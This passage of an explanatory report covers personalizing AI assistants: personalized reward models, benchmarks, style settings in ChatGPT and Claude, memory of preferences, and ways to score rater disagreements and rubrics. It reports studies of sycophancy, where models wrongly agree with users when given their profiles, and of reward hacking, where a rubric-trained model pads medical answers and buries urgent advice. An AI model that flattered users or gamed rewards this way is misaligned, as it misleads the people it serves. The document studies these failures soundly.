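The personas are only loosely accurate. Participants in the PRISM dataset wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from an assistant, and the researchers used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each persona matched its owner's statement. With the largest Llama model, 56 per cent matched, but so did 46 to 47 per cent of personas paired with a random person's statement. An ordinary reward model, trained on thousands of other people's choices from the same sites without information about individual users,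 also did better than any persona. It reached 71.5 per cent on the Arena votes, and adding personas raised this to 72.2, a gain well within the margin of error.

In-context adaptation uses no persona. The developer puts a few of the user's choices in the prompt, and the model infers the pattern without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, proved that for a simplified model this can fail for some new users, however many examples they supply. It fails because the probability of a choice rises more and more slowly as the preference behind it gets stronger. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 between two scores means the user picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, a gap of 2 means 88 per cent and a gap of 4 means 98 per cent. A network that converts choices into strengths by one fixed multiplication can't correct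 for this for every user. Sun and colleagues remove the bias by adding the time each choice took, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference.

The proof concerns a single-layer transformer, and a standard statistical fit to unlimited choices by one person could recover the strengths of their preferences, so the limit may not apply to larger models. Response times could still help when there are few choices, but developers would have to allow for reading time, since people take longer to click after a long answer, even one they hate.

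### Few choices, and tastes that move

Few people make enough recorded choices to train a reward model on. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found that 115 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users had cast at least 25 votes. They ranked the language models separately for each of these 115 users. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 when they used Elo ratings and 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry formula.

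Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail most individuals. But these users had an average of about 59 prompts each, spread over 20 models, so a typical model appeared in only about six of each user's comparisons. Rankings from so few votes would differ from the overall ranking even if everyone had the same taste. The two formulas also gave very different results from the same votes.

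People also contradict themselves, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68 per cent of their choices. If each of them picked a favourite with probability p both times, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8. Even a perfect model of such a person would predict at most about 80 per cent of their choices, so a score of 62 per cent is closer to the maximum than it looks.

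A user's tastes also vary by task, and a single code or persona blends them together. One version of PAL lets each prototype's ideal point depend on the prompt. Developers could also infer the code from only the user's choices on similar prompts, but they would then have even fewer choices to learn from.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the best-validated test of how well reward models judge an answer's fit to a particular person. It contains 2,830 questions people posted online about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question comes with a list of points the asker wanted an answer to cover and up to ten of the asker's earlier posts. Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench is a different test set, made up of filtered votes from Arena and PRISM.

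Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers of at most 100 words to each question. For the chosen answer, the researchers told it to cover the points on the list. For the rejected one, they gave it the same list but described the points as things the user did not want. They told it to match the user's tone, preferred level of detail and format in both answers.

Five people then rated the answers from 1 to 5. When a rater criticised an answer, the researchers had it rewritten. This affected 156 pairs in one round and 26 in the next. The table gives the range of average scores across the three subjects.

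| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevant and follows instructions | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
| Helpful and harmless | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |
| Covers the user's own points | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |

The pairs differ mainly in fit to the user, as the researchers intended, but the rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on every general quality. The raters judged the answers against the list, and the people who had asked the questions never chose between them.

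Reward models then had to pick the chosen answer from each pair. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B, an ordinary reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
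| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

The best score was 75.94 per cent, and the methods designed for personalization did worst. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the benchmark has only one question per user and no past choices, which these methods normally learn from. Ma and colleagues had to adapt the methods, train them on Arena votes and use the user's earlier posts in place of past choices. The figures in the table are also for versions that did not receive a user profile. Adding one usually helped a little when the base model was Llama 3.1 8B. PAL rose by 3 to 7 points, and variational preference learning reached 70.5 per cent on lifestyle questions. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on a smaller Llama model scored 69 to 71 per cent without the profile, better than any of the personalized methods built on the same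 model.

The general models did not see the profile either, so 75.94 per cent is how often Gemini correctly guessed what a stranger wanted. Pasting the user's old posts into the prompt made most models worse. They did better when a separate model first turned the posts into a predicted list of points. Gemini scored between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent when the researchers gave it the true list, which is not surprising because the same list had guided the writing of the answers.

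One example shows how models can do well without knowing the user. A PhD student bored with their research asks, "should I tell my supervisor?" The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer advises the student to make the work more stimulating and never deals with the supervisor. Most readers would prefer the chosen answer because it answers the question.

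The example also shows that the pairs mostly test content. Both answers address the student in much the same manner but differ in what they cover, which is a matter of completeness, a component of substance. A program given only stylistic features, such as sentence length and punctuation, could pick the chosen answer at most 65 per cent of the time. A high score would therefore show that a reward model could work out what a person needs to know, but it would be little evidence of whether the model had learned that Ruth dislikes exclamation marks.

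### Learning a user's opinions

Suppose Colin compares several pairs of answers about a quarrel with his sister and always picks the one that takes his side. The methods above treat this preference the same way as a liking for short paragraphs. A personalized reward model would learn both, and an assistant trained on its scores would give him short answers that agree with him. Ryan and colleagues distinguish personalizing content, such as opinions and values, from personalizing presentation, such as format and length. They note that a choice without an explanation can reflect either, and warn that personalization could make sycophancy worse.

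People who compare AI answers have, on average, a fairly weak preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Arena votes, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8 per cent, with ties in the rest. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's dataset and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. But when Arena users made unfounded moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points. A reward model fitted to one person may learn a much stronger preference for agreement than a model trained on everyone's choices, because it learns that person's tendency rather than the average.

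Most experiments on this risk have tested a simpler kind of personalization, in which the assistant reads a description of the user before it replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented people, each containing a claim that an assistant ought to question. They sent every message to 14 models, with and without other text before it, and measured how often each model wrongly agreed.

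| Text before the message | Change in wrongful agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person the message was written for | +6.97 |
| That profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| That profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A different person's profile | Little change |
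| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |

The matching profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The added length doesn't explain this, because a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. Each message was written to suit its invented author, so part of the effect may come from the profile making the claim seem better founded. The people and messages were artificial, so the figures don't show how often real assistants flatter real users.

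*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also reports that several models agreed with users more when given memory profiles of them, but Llama 4 Scout did not, possibly because it wrote poor profiles. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants with long-term memory for three failures: accepting false facts connected with the user's profile, confirming memories the assistant never stored, and always taking the user's side in moral disputes.

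Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that the effect of personalization depends on the task. They gave nine models the same questions with and without a randomly chosen persona, and an LLM judge compared the two replies. A result of 50 per cent would mean that the persona made no difference.

| Reply with the persona had more... | Requests for advice | Disputes in which Reddit users blamed the poster |
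|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

With a persona, the models gave advice more gently but were more willing to question how the user had described the problem. In the Reddit disputes, their tone softened, but they blamed the user about as often as before. But when a user disagreed with the model's position in a debate, the reply with a persona was more open to the user's view in 72.6 per cent of comparisons. In longer debates with one model, a persona alone did not significantly increase how often it changed sides, but arguments that drew on the persona's life did. On factual questions, personalization did not systematically make sycophancy worse.

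The models may have kept their judgement when they gave advice because these personas, unlike the matching profiles in the other experiment, were unrelated to the questions. The only judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model.

### Limiting the personal part to taste

The obvious remedy is to let the user's profile influence only tone, length and layout. Kelley and Riedl say that personalization should ideally change how a model communicates without affecting its accuracy, but they measured existing models and did not build one with that limit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or withholding them when a user needs correcting, but tested neither. Their results for Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that a model can read a profile without agreeing with the user much more than before, but don't show whether it used the profile to suit the user's taste.

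The rule of holding the information fixed suggests how to train a reward model for one user. If Colin chooses only between versions of an answer that make the same claims with the same certainty, the model can learn that he likes short paragraphs and a friendly tone, but not that he likes being told he is right. The developer has to write these matched versions and can't use Colin's votes from ordinary conversations, because the answers there usually differ in content too.

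Even then, Colin might take a warm reply as agreement. Kelley and Riedl raise this possibility about real users, who may not distinguish sympathy from endorsement as clearly as researchers do. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a friendly tone alone did not make people more sure that they were in the right, but those replies were not fitted to the reader. A developer would therefore still need to ask Colin what he thinks the assistant told him about the quarrel.

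## Letting users set the style

A personalized reward model has to infer from Ruth's past choices that she likes short answers. She could also simply ask for them.

Suppose half of an assistant's users want answers of about 50 words and the other half want about 500. If people are happy with any answer within a third of their ideal length, the average of 275 words suits nobody, while 50 words suits half the users. A length setting can suit everybody, and it needs one instruction from each user instead of dozens of recorded choices.

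### Training a model to write to order

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, describe an early way to build such a setting, a training method called SteerLM. It works like this:

1. Raters score answers on several attributes. For HelpSteer, about 200 people in the United States scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on the five attributes that HelpSteer2 later reused.
2. A smaller model learns to predict these scores and then scores the answers in another collection of conversations.
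3. The main model trains on those conversations with the scores attached to each prompt. It learns what an answer with a verbosity of 1 looks like, and what one with a verbosity of 4 looks like.
4. Whoever uses the finished model sets the values they want.

The method gives the 50-word and 500-word answers different labels, which keeps them apart in training. Raters also don't need to like the same length, because two people can both give an answer a 4 for verbosity even if only one of them enjoyed reading it. The scores are still approximate, since raters agreed only moderately about verbosity in the later HelpSteer2 dataset.

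Correctness is a different kind of setting, because hardly anybody wants a less correct answer. In normal use, the researchers set all five HelpSteer attributes to 4 out of 4. That makes sense for correctness, but it also steered the model toward long, complex answers unless somebody changed the values.

When Wang and colleagues raised the verbosity value, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters (roughly 70 to 190 words). That range would nearly satisfy people who want 50 words, but not people who want 500. Raising the complexity value had a smaller effect, moving the average reading level from US grade 8.5 to 9.1.

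SteerLM's training never checked whether the model's own answers matched the values it received. Wang and colleagues added such a check in SteerLM 2.0, which they introduced with HelpSteer2 in 2024. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer, given the requested values) ∝ P(requested values, given the answer) × P(answer)

Suppose Ruth asks for the lowest verbosity and the model is equally likely to write answers of 40, 100 and 300 words. A reward model estimates the chance that a rater would give each answer the lowest verbosity score, say 80, 15 and 5 per cent. Training then pushes the model towards giving the three answers in those proportions. Researchers still use the older method, which puts a list of attributes and levels in front of each question, for comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on building this kind of control into a model's first stage of training, includes it as a baseline.

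### Settings in ChatGPT and Claude

Commercial assistants offer similar controls. ChatGPT users could already choose a personality, and in December 2025 OpenAI added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

| Product | Setting | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Base style and tone | Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical |
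| ChatGPT | Warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, emoji | More, default or less of each |
| OpenAI's models, for developers | Verbosity | Low, medium, high |
| Claude, before recent changes | Style | Formal, Concise, Explanatory, Learning, or a custom style |

Developers set the verbosity value, which OpenAI's *Class ResponseTextConfig* documents for Java programmers. None of ChatGPT's four adjustments controls length. Users who want 50 words can choose Efficient, but those who want 500 have to ask in a message or in custom instructions, a box for standing requests.

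Anthropic's *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* introduced styles with three presets and a way to create others. Users could upload a writing sample and have Claude generate a style from it. Anthropic is now removing the Formal, Concise and Explanatory presets. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, custom styles will become skills, which are sets of instructions that Claude can load, but they will stay off until the user enables them. Users who don't notice the change will go back to Claude's default way of writing.

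Anthropic and OpenAI both separate style from other things a user might want to change. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* distinguishes styles, which cover tone and format, from the context and guidance that users supply elsewhere. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* explains that a personality changes neither what ChatGPT can do nor its safety rules. A personality also applies only to how ChatGPT talks to the user, so if a user who has chosen Quirky asks for a job application, ChatGPT should write it to suit the user's instructions and the occasion.

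The companies' general rulebooks for their models make a similar distinction. OpenAI's Model Spec treats most matters of style as defaults that users can override, sometimes by the way they write, but users can't override its most basic safety rules. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a user can ask for harsh feedback without diplomatic softening, but Claude should still be honest.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* goes further and comes close to the rule of holding the information fixed. When a user asks for less warmth or enthusiasm, ChatGPT is supposed to change only the tone and keep its answers just as long and complete. Its answers should also stay complete when a user asks for fewer emoji.

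### A style that spread to people who hadn't chosen it

A setting gives each user a choice only if its effects stay with the people who chose it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how ChatGPT's former Nerdy personality affected other users too. The personality combined written instructions to be playful with a reward in training for answers in that style. Nobody had noticed that the reward favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In a later comparison of answers to the same problems, the reward tended to score the ones with these creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

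ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of its responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the training reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, but it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor did.

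The goblins are harmless, but other habits could spread the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more mistakes, so a developer who rewarded warmth for users of a friendly setting might pass some of those mistakes on to people who hadn't chosen it. A written instruction carries less of this risk because it doesn't alter the model, though developers can reintroduce the risk by training the model on the answers it gives under that instruction.

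### Remembering a preference and acting on it

Users also need the assistant to keep to a style after they have asked for it. *Why Bother Me Again?*, published in October 2026, tested this over months of simulated use with four invented users. The researchers based these users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, changing names and places so that a model couldn't recognise them.

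Each user had 14 preferences about how an assistant should help, such as how much to write, how much reasoning to show and whether to send reminders unprompted. Each preference had a setting for work and one for personal life, which could differ. A language model played the user through 94 conversations and five further events that changed a preference, spread over four months of story time. The users only reacted to what the assistant did, for example by objecting to a reminder, and never named a setting. The researchers then gave the assistant new tasks and recorded which settings it chose.

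| What the assistant had to go on | Correct settings |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a random guess) | 45.2% |
| No memory, only the model's usual habits | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search past conversations | 49.9 to 50.0% |
| A file of notes that it read in full | 59.2% |
| The correct setting, stated in the prompt | About 99% |

The search systems failed because they looked for past text that resembled the user's new message. If the user mentioned a meeting, the systems retrieved text about earlier meetings, not the complaint about reminders. The search results contained a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file of notes.

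The last row is the best argument for asking users what they prefer, because stating a preference worked far better than leaving the assistant to learn it from four months of reactions. But assistants didn't always follow the setting they chose. Five settings were especially hard, including "terse", hiding the reasoning and offering few options. Even when the assistant knew and selected the right one of these, an LLM judge passed only 60 per cent of its replies, against 95 per cent for the other 25 settings. Assistants that had chosen to hide their reasoning sometimes added a section explaining their choice anyway. Half of the people in the 50-and-500 example would run into this problem, because models tend to write too much.

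Assistants also apply preferences from one setting in another. Where a user wanted different things at work and at home, the assistant with the notes file got both right in only 14.4 per cent of cases, compared with 21.8 per cent for the assistant with no memory. The notes recorded what the user wanted but often not where. ChatGPT's menu has the same problem, since a new base style applies to every conversation, including old ones, so somebody who picks Efficient for spreadsheets will also get it when they want to talk about a divorce.

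The same model simulated these users and scored the assistants' replies, so the percentages may not hold for real people. Many of the 14 preferences also concern when an assistant should act, which isn't purely a matter of taste. The assistants generally did better on the preferences about wording.

### Most people keep the default

A setting helps only the people who use it. Suppose half of an assistant's users want 50-word answers, half want 500-word answers, and the default is 50. If one in ten of the people who want 500 words finds the setting and changes it, the share of satisfied users rises from 50 to 55 per cent, and the other 45 per cent still get the length the developer chose.

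There is little public evidence on how many people change these settings. The broadcaster Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, reported anecdotally that hardly any acquaintances had changed ChatGPT's. Nerdy's 2.5 per cent is a better figure, but it covers only one of several personalities and counts responses, not people. The closest comparison is with the menu for choosing a model. Willison (2025) quotes figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the share of users who used reasoning models each day. In August 2025 it rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 per cent to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. Willison took the earlier figures as a sign of how few people had used the menu to switch from the standard model. This is weak evidence about style, because some of those who didn't switch may not have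 needed a reasoning model.

Leaving a setting unchanged is at best evidence that a user approves of the default, even when the setting controls a matter of taste. A person who has never opened the settings menu may like the default, may not know the menu exists, or may think a mild annoyance isn't worth a minute's effort.

Developers also change the default without asking users. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's standard model for all users with one meant to be more accurate and to use fewer gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Users who had liked the emoji would have had to ask for them back. The change may also have altered what "less" means for users who had already adjusted the setting, because "less" is relative to the default.

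In some ways assistants are going back to guessing what users want. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that since 7 October, GPT-6 can choose whether to answer with text, a diagram, a side-by-side comparison or a working calculator. Guessing is easier to defend for layout than for humour, because the best layout depends partly on the question.

### Choosing before seeing

Some people can't say what they want until they see it. When Ruth asked for three sentences, she was predicting what she would like. Choosing between "Candid" and "Efficient" is also a prediction, but a vaguer one, because she can't tell from the names how long or how blunt the answers will be.

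One remedy is to show people the effect of each choice as they make it. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* describes a study in which ten British people adjusted nine sliders, each with three positions, for qualities such as friendliness, detail and complexity. Participants moved one slider at a time, read the answers, and kept the position they liked best before going on to the next. The researchers had prepared answers to three questions for every combination of positions, 59,049 answers in all.

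The study reports how personality was related to these choices but not which positions people chose, so it can't help a developer set a default. It found that more extraverted people tended to prefer less friendly and less detailed answers. The researchers rightly advise caution, because they tested 54 combinations of a trait and a feature on 162 usable choices from only ten people.

An assistant could use a simpler version of the method by writing the first answer at two lengths and asking the user which one to imitate. But a longer answer can look more accurate than a short one, so the user might choose a 500-word answer for that reason and then have to read 500 words every time.

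### When a style request changes the content

Komando warns that ChatGPT's settings change its tone but not its accuracy, so a wrong answer without emoji is still wrong. The warning is useful, but the settings sometimes change more than tone.

HelpSteer's complexity setting, for example, can change an answer's content as well as its wording. Asked "What is gravity?" at a low setting, the model described a force that pulls things together and keeps the planets in orbit. At a high setting, it explained that gravity results from the curvature of spacetime. A student who chose the low setting for its easier wording would not learn about the curvature.

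In OpenAI's own examples, too, the advice changes with the style. On its help page for warmth and enthusiasm, the less warm answer to a request for job interview tips recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics in advance, and the warmer one mentions neither. On the page on personalities, a user asks for quick advice before a big presentation. The default answer suggests a slow breath and eye contact, while the Efficient answer suggests choosing one core message and repeating it. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the answer is "probably" or "yes" in some styles, while the Efficient answer is that nobody can conclude anything from an hour's silence.

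Another sample, in the Quirky style, places ants' fungus farms in the time of the dinosaurs. Biologists estimate that ants began farming about 66 million years ago, just after the dinosaurs died out, or later, so the joke seems to have introduced a mistake that the plainer samples avoid. These are short illustrations, and a model's advice also varies when it answers the same question twice in the same style. They show that content can change with style, but not how often it does.

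Asking for warmth can also make an assistant less accurate. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Shi and colleagues' trivia questions fell 11 points when it was asked to be warm. Users who choose a friendly setting probably don't expect worse answers to factual questions. The evidence on brevity is less direct. In Elsweiler and colleagues' simulations, terse users got fewer facts, but they hadn't asked for short answers.

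The names of the settings can add to the confusion. OpenAI describes Candid as the style that gives honest feedback and points out risks and gaps. A user could easily conclude that honesty is only one of seven options, though OpenAI doesn't say that the other styles are less honest. Komando nearly draws that conclusion when it recommends Efficient to readers who would "rather have short answers than honest ones". If Colin's plan for repaying his sister won't work, he needs to know that in every style, and the setting should decide only whether he hears it gently, bluntly or with a joke.

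Developers can test for this by asking one question under every setting and checking each answer against the same list of points. Colin's paracetamol question would be a good one to include, since a safe answer can be short: "Adults can take up to four grams in 24 hours. Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, so count those too." That is 22 words, well within a limit of 50. If he had set a limit of ten, the warning would not fit, and the assistant ought to exceed the limit or tell him that it has left something out.

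## Scoring each component by its own rule

Suppose ten raters see Colin's question about paracetamol twice, each time with two answers. The first time, one answer gives a daily limit of four grams and the other gives eight. Seven raters prefer the eight-gram answer because it is friendlier and sounds more confident. The second time, both answers give the four-gram limit and the warning about cold remedies, but one is 25 words long and the other is 150. Seven raters prefer the short one.

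Ordinary reward-model training treats the two votes alike because both are 7 to 3. But the seven who chose eight grams were wrong, while nobody was wrong about the length. The developer should check the vote on grams and probably overturn it, and should keep both answers from the vote on length.

### When raters split over a fact

A dose can be checked on the packet in a minute, but checking other facts takes an expert. Medical researchers have a routine for this. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, two trained optometrists graded photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes, without seeing each other's grades. When they disagreed, a senior eye specialist decided, and the researchers treated that decision as the correct grade.

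Adjudication can also train the people who disagreed. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two junior retina doctors took their disagreements to a senior specialist every week. After eight meetings, their kappa for severity was about 0.9, but they still agreed only moderately when they measured how much of the retina had lost its blood supply (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the improvement may have come from learning the specialist's habits, so the method depends on the specialist being right.

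Experts are less useful when developers ask them for a single overall verdict. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts who judged each pair in MultiPref disagreed half the time. When both experts agreed and both crowd workers agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of pairs. Some crowd workers may have missed errors, or the experts may have preferred a different style. Developers would learn more by asking the experts only about the facts.

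When there is no packet and no expert, the votes can sometimes show that the minority is right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would vote. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be outnumbered because they knew the mistake was common. The method picks whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted.

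Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose eight grams and 30 choose four, but on average they predicted a split of 85 to 15. Four grams got more votes than predicted, so the method picks it. Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. The economist Aurélien Baillon, quoted by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, points out that if people have no idea what others think and guess an even split, the method returns the majority's answer. It also fails if none of the raters knows the right dose.

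The method would not work for the vote on length. If the long answer got more votes than the raters expected, that would mean they had misjudged each other's tastes, and the short answer would still suit the people who chose it.

### When raters split over length

For length, the developer should record who chose which answer and look for what the people in each group have in common. The three who chose 150 words may like to know the reason for a rule before they follow it. If the assistant can tell from someone's questions that they share this preference, it can give them the longer answer. Otherwise it can start with the short one and offer the rest.

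The size of the majority matters here, though it didn't for the dose, because one good pharmacist can settle a fact but ten raters are too few to show what millions of users prefer. If seven of the ten prefer the short answer, the share of all users who prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of people's views on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from the right population. Few developers could afford that for every prompt, so they would do better to ask many people about length in general, or to let users choose.

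### Mixed components and unclear prompts

For a mixed component, the developer checks the substance first, then asks about taste using only the answers that passed.

| What raters split over | Check first | Then leave to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Whether the shorter answer leaves out anything the user needs | How much more to write |
| Layout | Whether people can use each version, for example to find the time of the next tablet | Lists or paragraphs |
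| Technical level | What the reader already knows, and whether the simpler version is still true | How much of a challenge the reader wants |
| Expressed confidence | Whether the stated certainty matches the evidence | How to word the doubt, and where |

Prompts that leave out details need a step before any of these. Malaviya and colleagues sorted 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test assistants. They classed 76 per cent as open-ended and 18 per cent as lacking information that an answer needs, as in "What is the best team in the league?" Three language models all labelled 1,881 of the prompts as needing more context.

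A developer who can reach the user should ask about their situation. Otherwise, the developer should write out several plausible situations and have raters judge the answers under each. Raters who split 7 to 3 on the question about coffee might then agree on an answer for each situation. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that when a question leaves out these details, assistants' default answers suit people in rich Western countries better than people elsewhere.

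### Averages and minimum scores

After scoring the components separately, developers usually have to combine the scores, and how they do so can change the winner. Here, style means how well an answer suits the user's taste.

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Equal average | Geometric mean | Minimum of 0.8 for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.77 | Fails |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Passes |

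With an equal average, A wins because its style makes up for its errors. B wins once correctness counts for more than 62.5 per cent. But a weighted average always lets good style make up for some errors. If correctness counts for 70 per cent, an answer with 0.75 for correctness and perfect style scores 0.825 and beats B, which scores 0.78.

The United Nations faced a similar problem with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the UN replaced the ordinary average with a geometric mean so that a gain on one measure would no longer fully make up for a loss on another. For two scores, the geometric mean is the square root of their product. A score near zero pulls the geometric mean down sharply, but A still wins in the table because 0.6 isn't low enough to change the result.

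The developer can instead set a minimum score, rejecting every answer below 0.8 for correctness, however pleasant, and ranking the rest by taste. Answer A falls below the minimum, so B wins.

The minimum has to apply to the claims that matter, because an answer that is right about everything except the dose could still pass. Developers can avoid this by marking some requirements as mandatory. In *Bank-World (2026)*, a test of AI agents on banking tasks, the score for simple tasks is:

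score = G × (weight of the criteria met / total weight)

G is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 if it misses any. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly softer rule to train models that answer questions about images. An answer scores 0 if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

With such rules, one mistake by the checker reduces a good answer's score to zero. The rules can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If every answer in a batch fails, a near miss gets the same zero as a dangerous answer. Developers should therefore keep mandatory requirements few and serious. They shouldn't set a minimum for any taste component, because a minimum for humour would reject the plain answers that users who dislike jokes want.

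*RewardBench 2 (2025)* includes a test of whether reward models put correctness before taste, using questions with several valid answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. An LLM judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the developer combines the results into a reward. Rubrics suit component-by-component scoring because each criterion could have its own rule, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking (2026)* reports that developers still add or average the results by default.

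Even equally weighted components may affect the overall score by different amounts. Suppose a judge's correctness score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when an answer is correct, while its layout score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when the layout is good. In an equally weighted average, good layout then adds four times as much as correctness.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* shows how badly adding up scores can go. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics with a weighted sum. They then scored it on the kind of criteria it had trained on and on held-out criteria written by physicians.

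| Model | Kind of criteria used in training | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in text.

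The researchers found the cause by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, so training encouraged the model to list more items. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Cutting the answers by 42 per cent made no difference, so length alone didn't explain the failure. Keeping the wording of the criteria but giving points only when every criterion in a group was met recovered about a third of the loss. The method in the last row of the table also cancels a group's points under certain conditions, such as when an answer delays urgent care. It does better than the sum on both measures, but still falls far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. An LLM judge did all the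 scoring, so the figures aren't doctors' own verdicts.

LLM judges are more trustworthy on some criteria than on others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared how five LLM judges and three human raters scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the correlation between pairs of scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Criterion | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges |
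|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Free of made-up content | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 |

On the checkable criterion, agreement between judges and people was 88 per cent as high as agreement among people. On the other two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues call subjective, it was 66 and 58 per cent as high. The judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, so judges who reach the same verdict may all be making the same mistake.

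But whether an answer contains made-up content is a question of fact, even if it is hard to check. So the judges do worse on criteria that are harder to check, and those aren't always matters of taste. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards (2025)* reports a similar pattern. LLM judges matched experts 78 to 84 per cent of the time on whether an answer addressed the requirements, and 50 to 66 per cent of the time on whether its plan of execution was clear.

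### What LLM judges do with split pairs

When people disagree about which of two answers is better, an LLM judge that compares whole answers can either name a winner or call a tie. Zhang and colleagues, who listed the causes of such disagreements, gave a judge the instructions from one of Arena's benchmarks and counted how often it named a winner.

| How the human raters voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
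|---|---|---|
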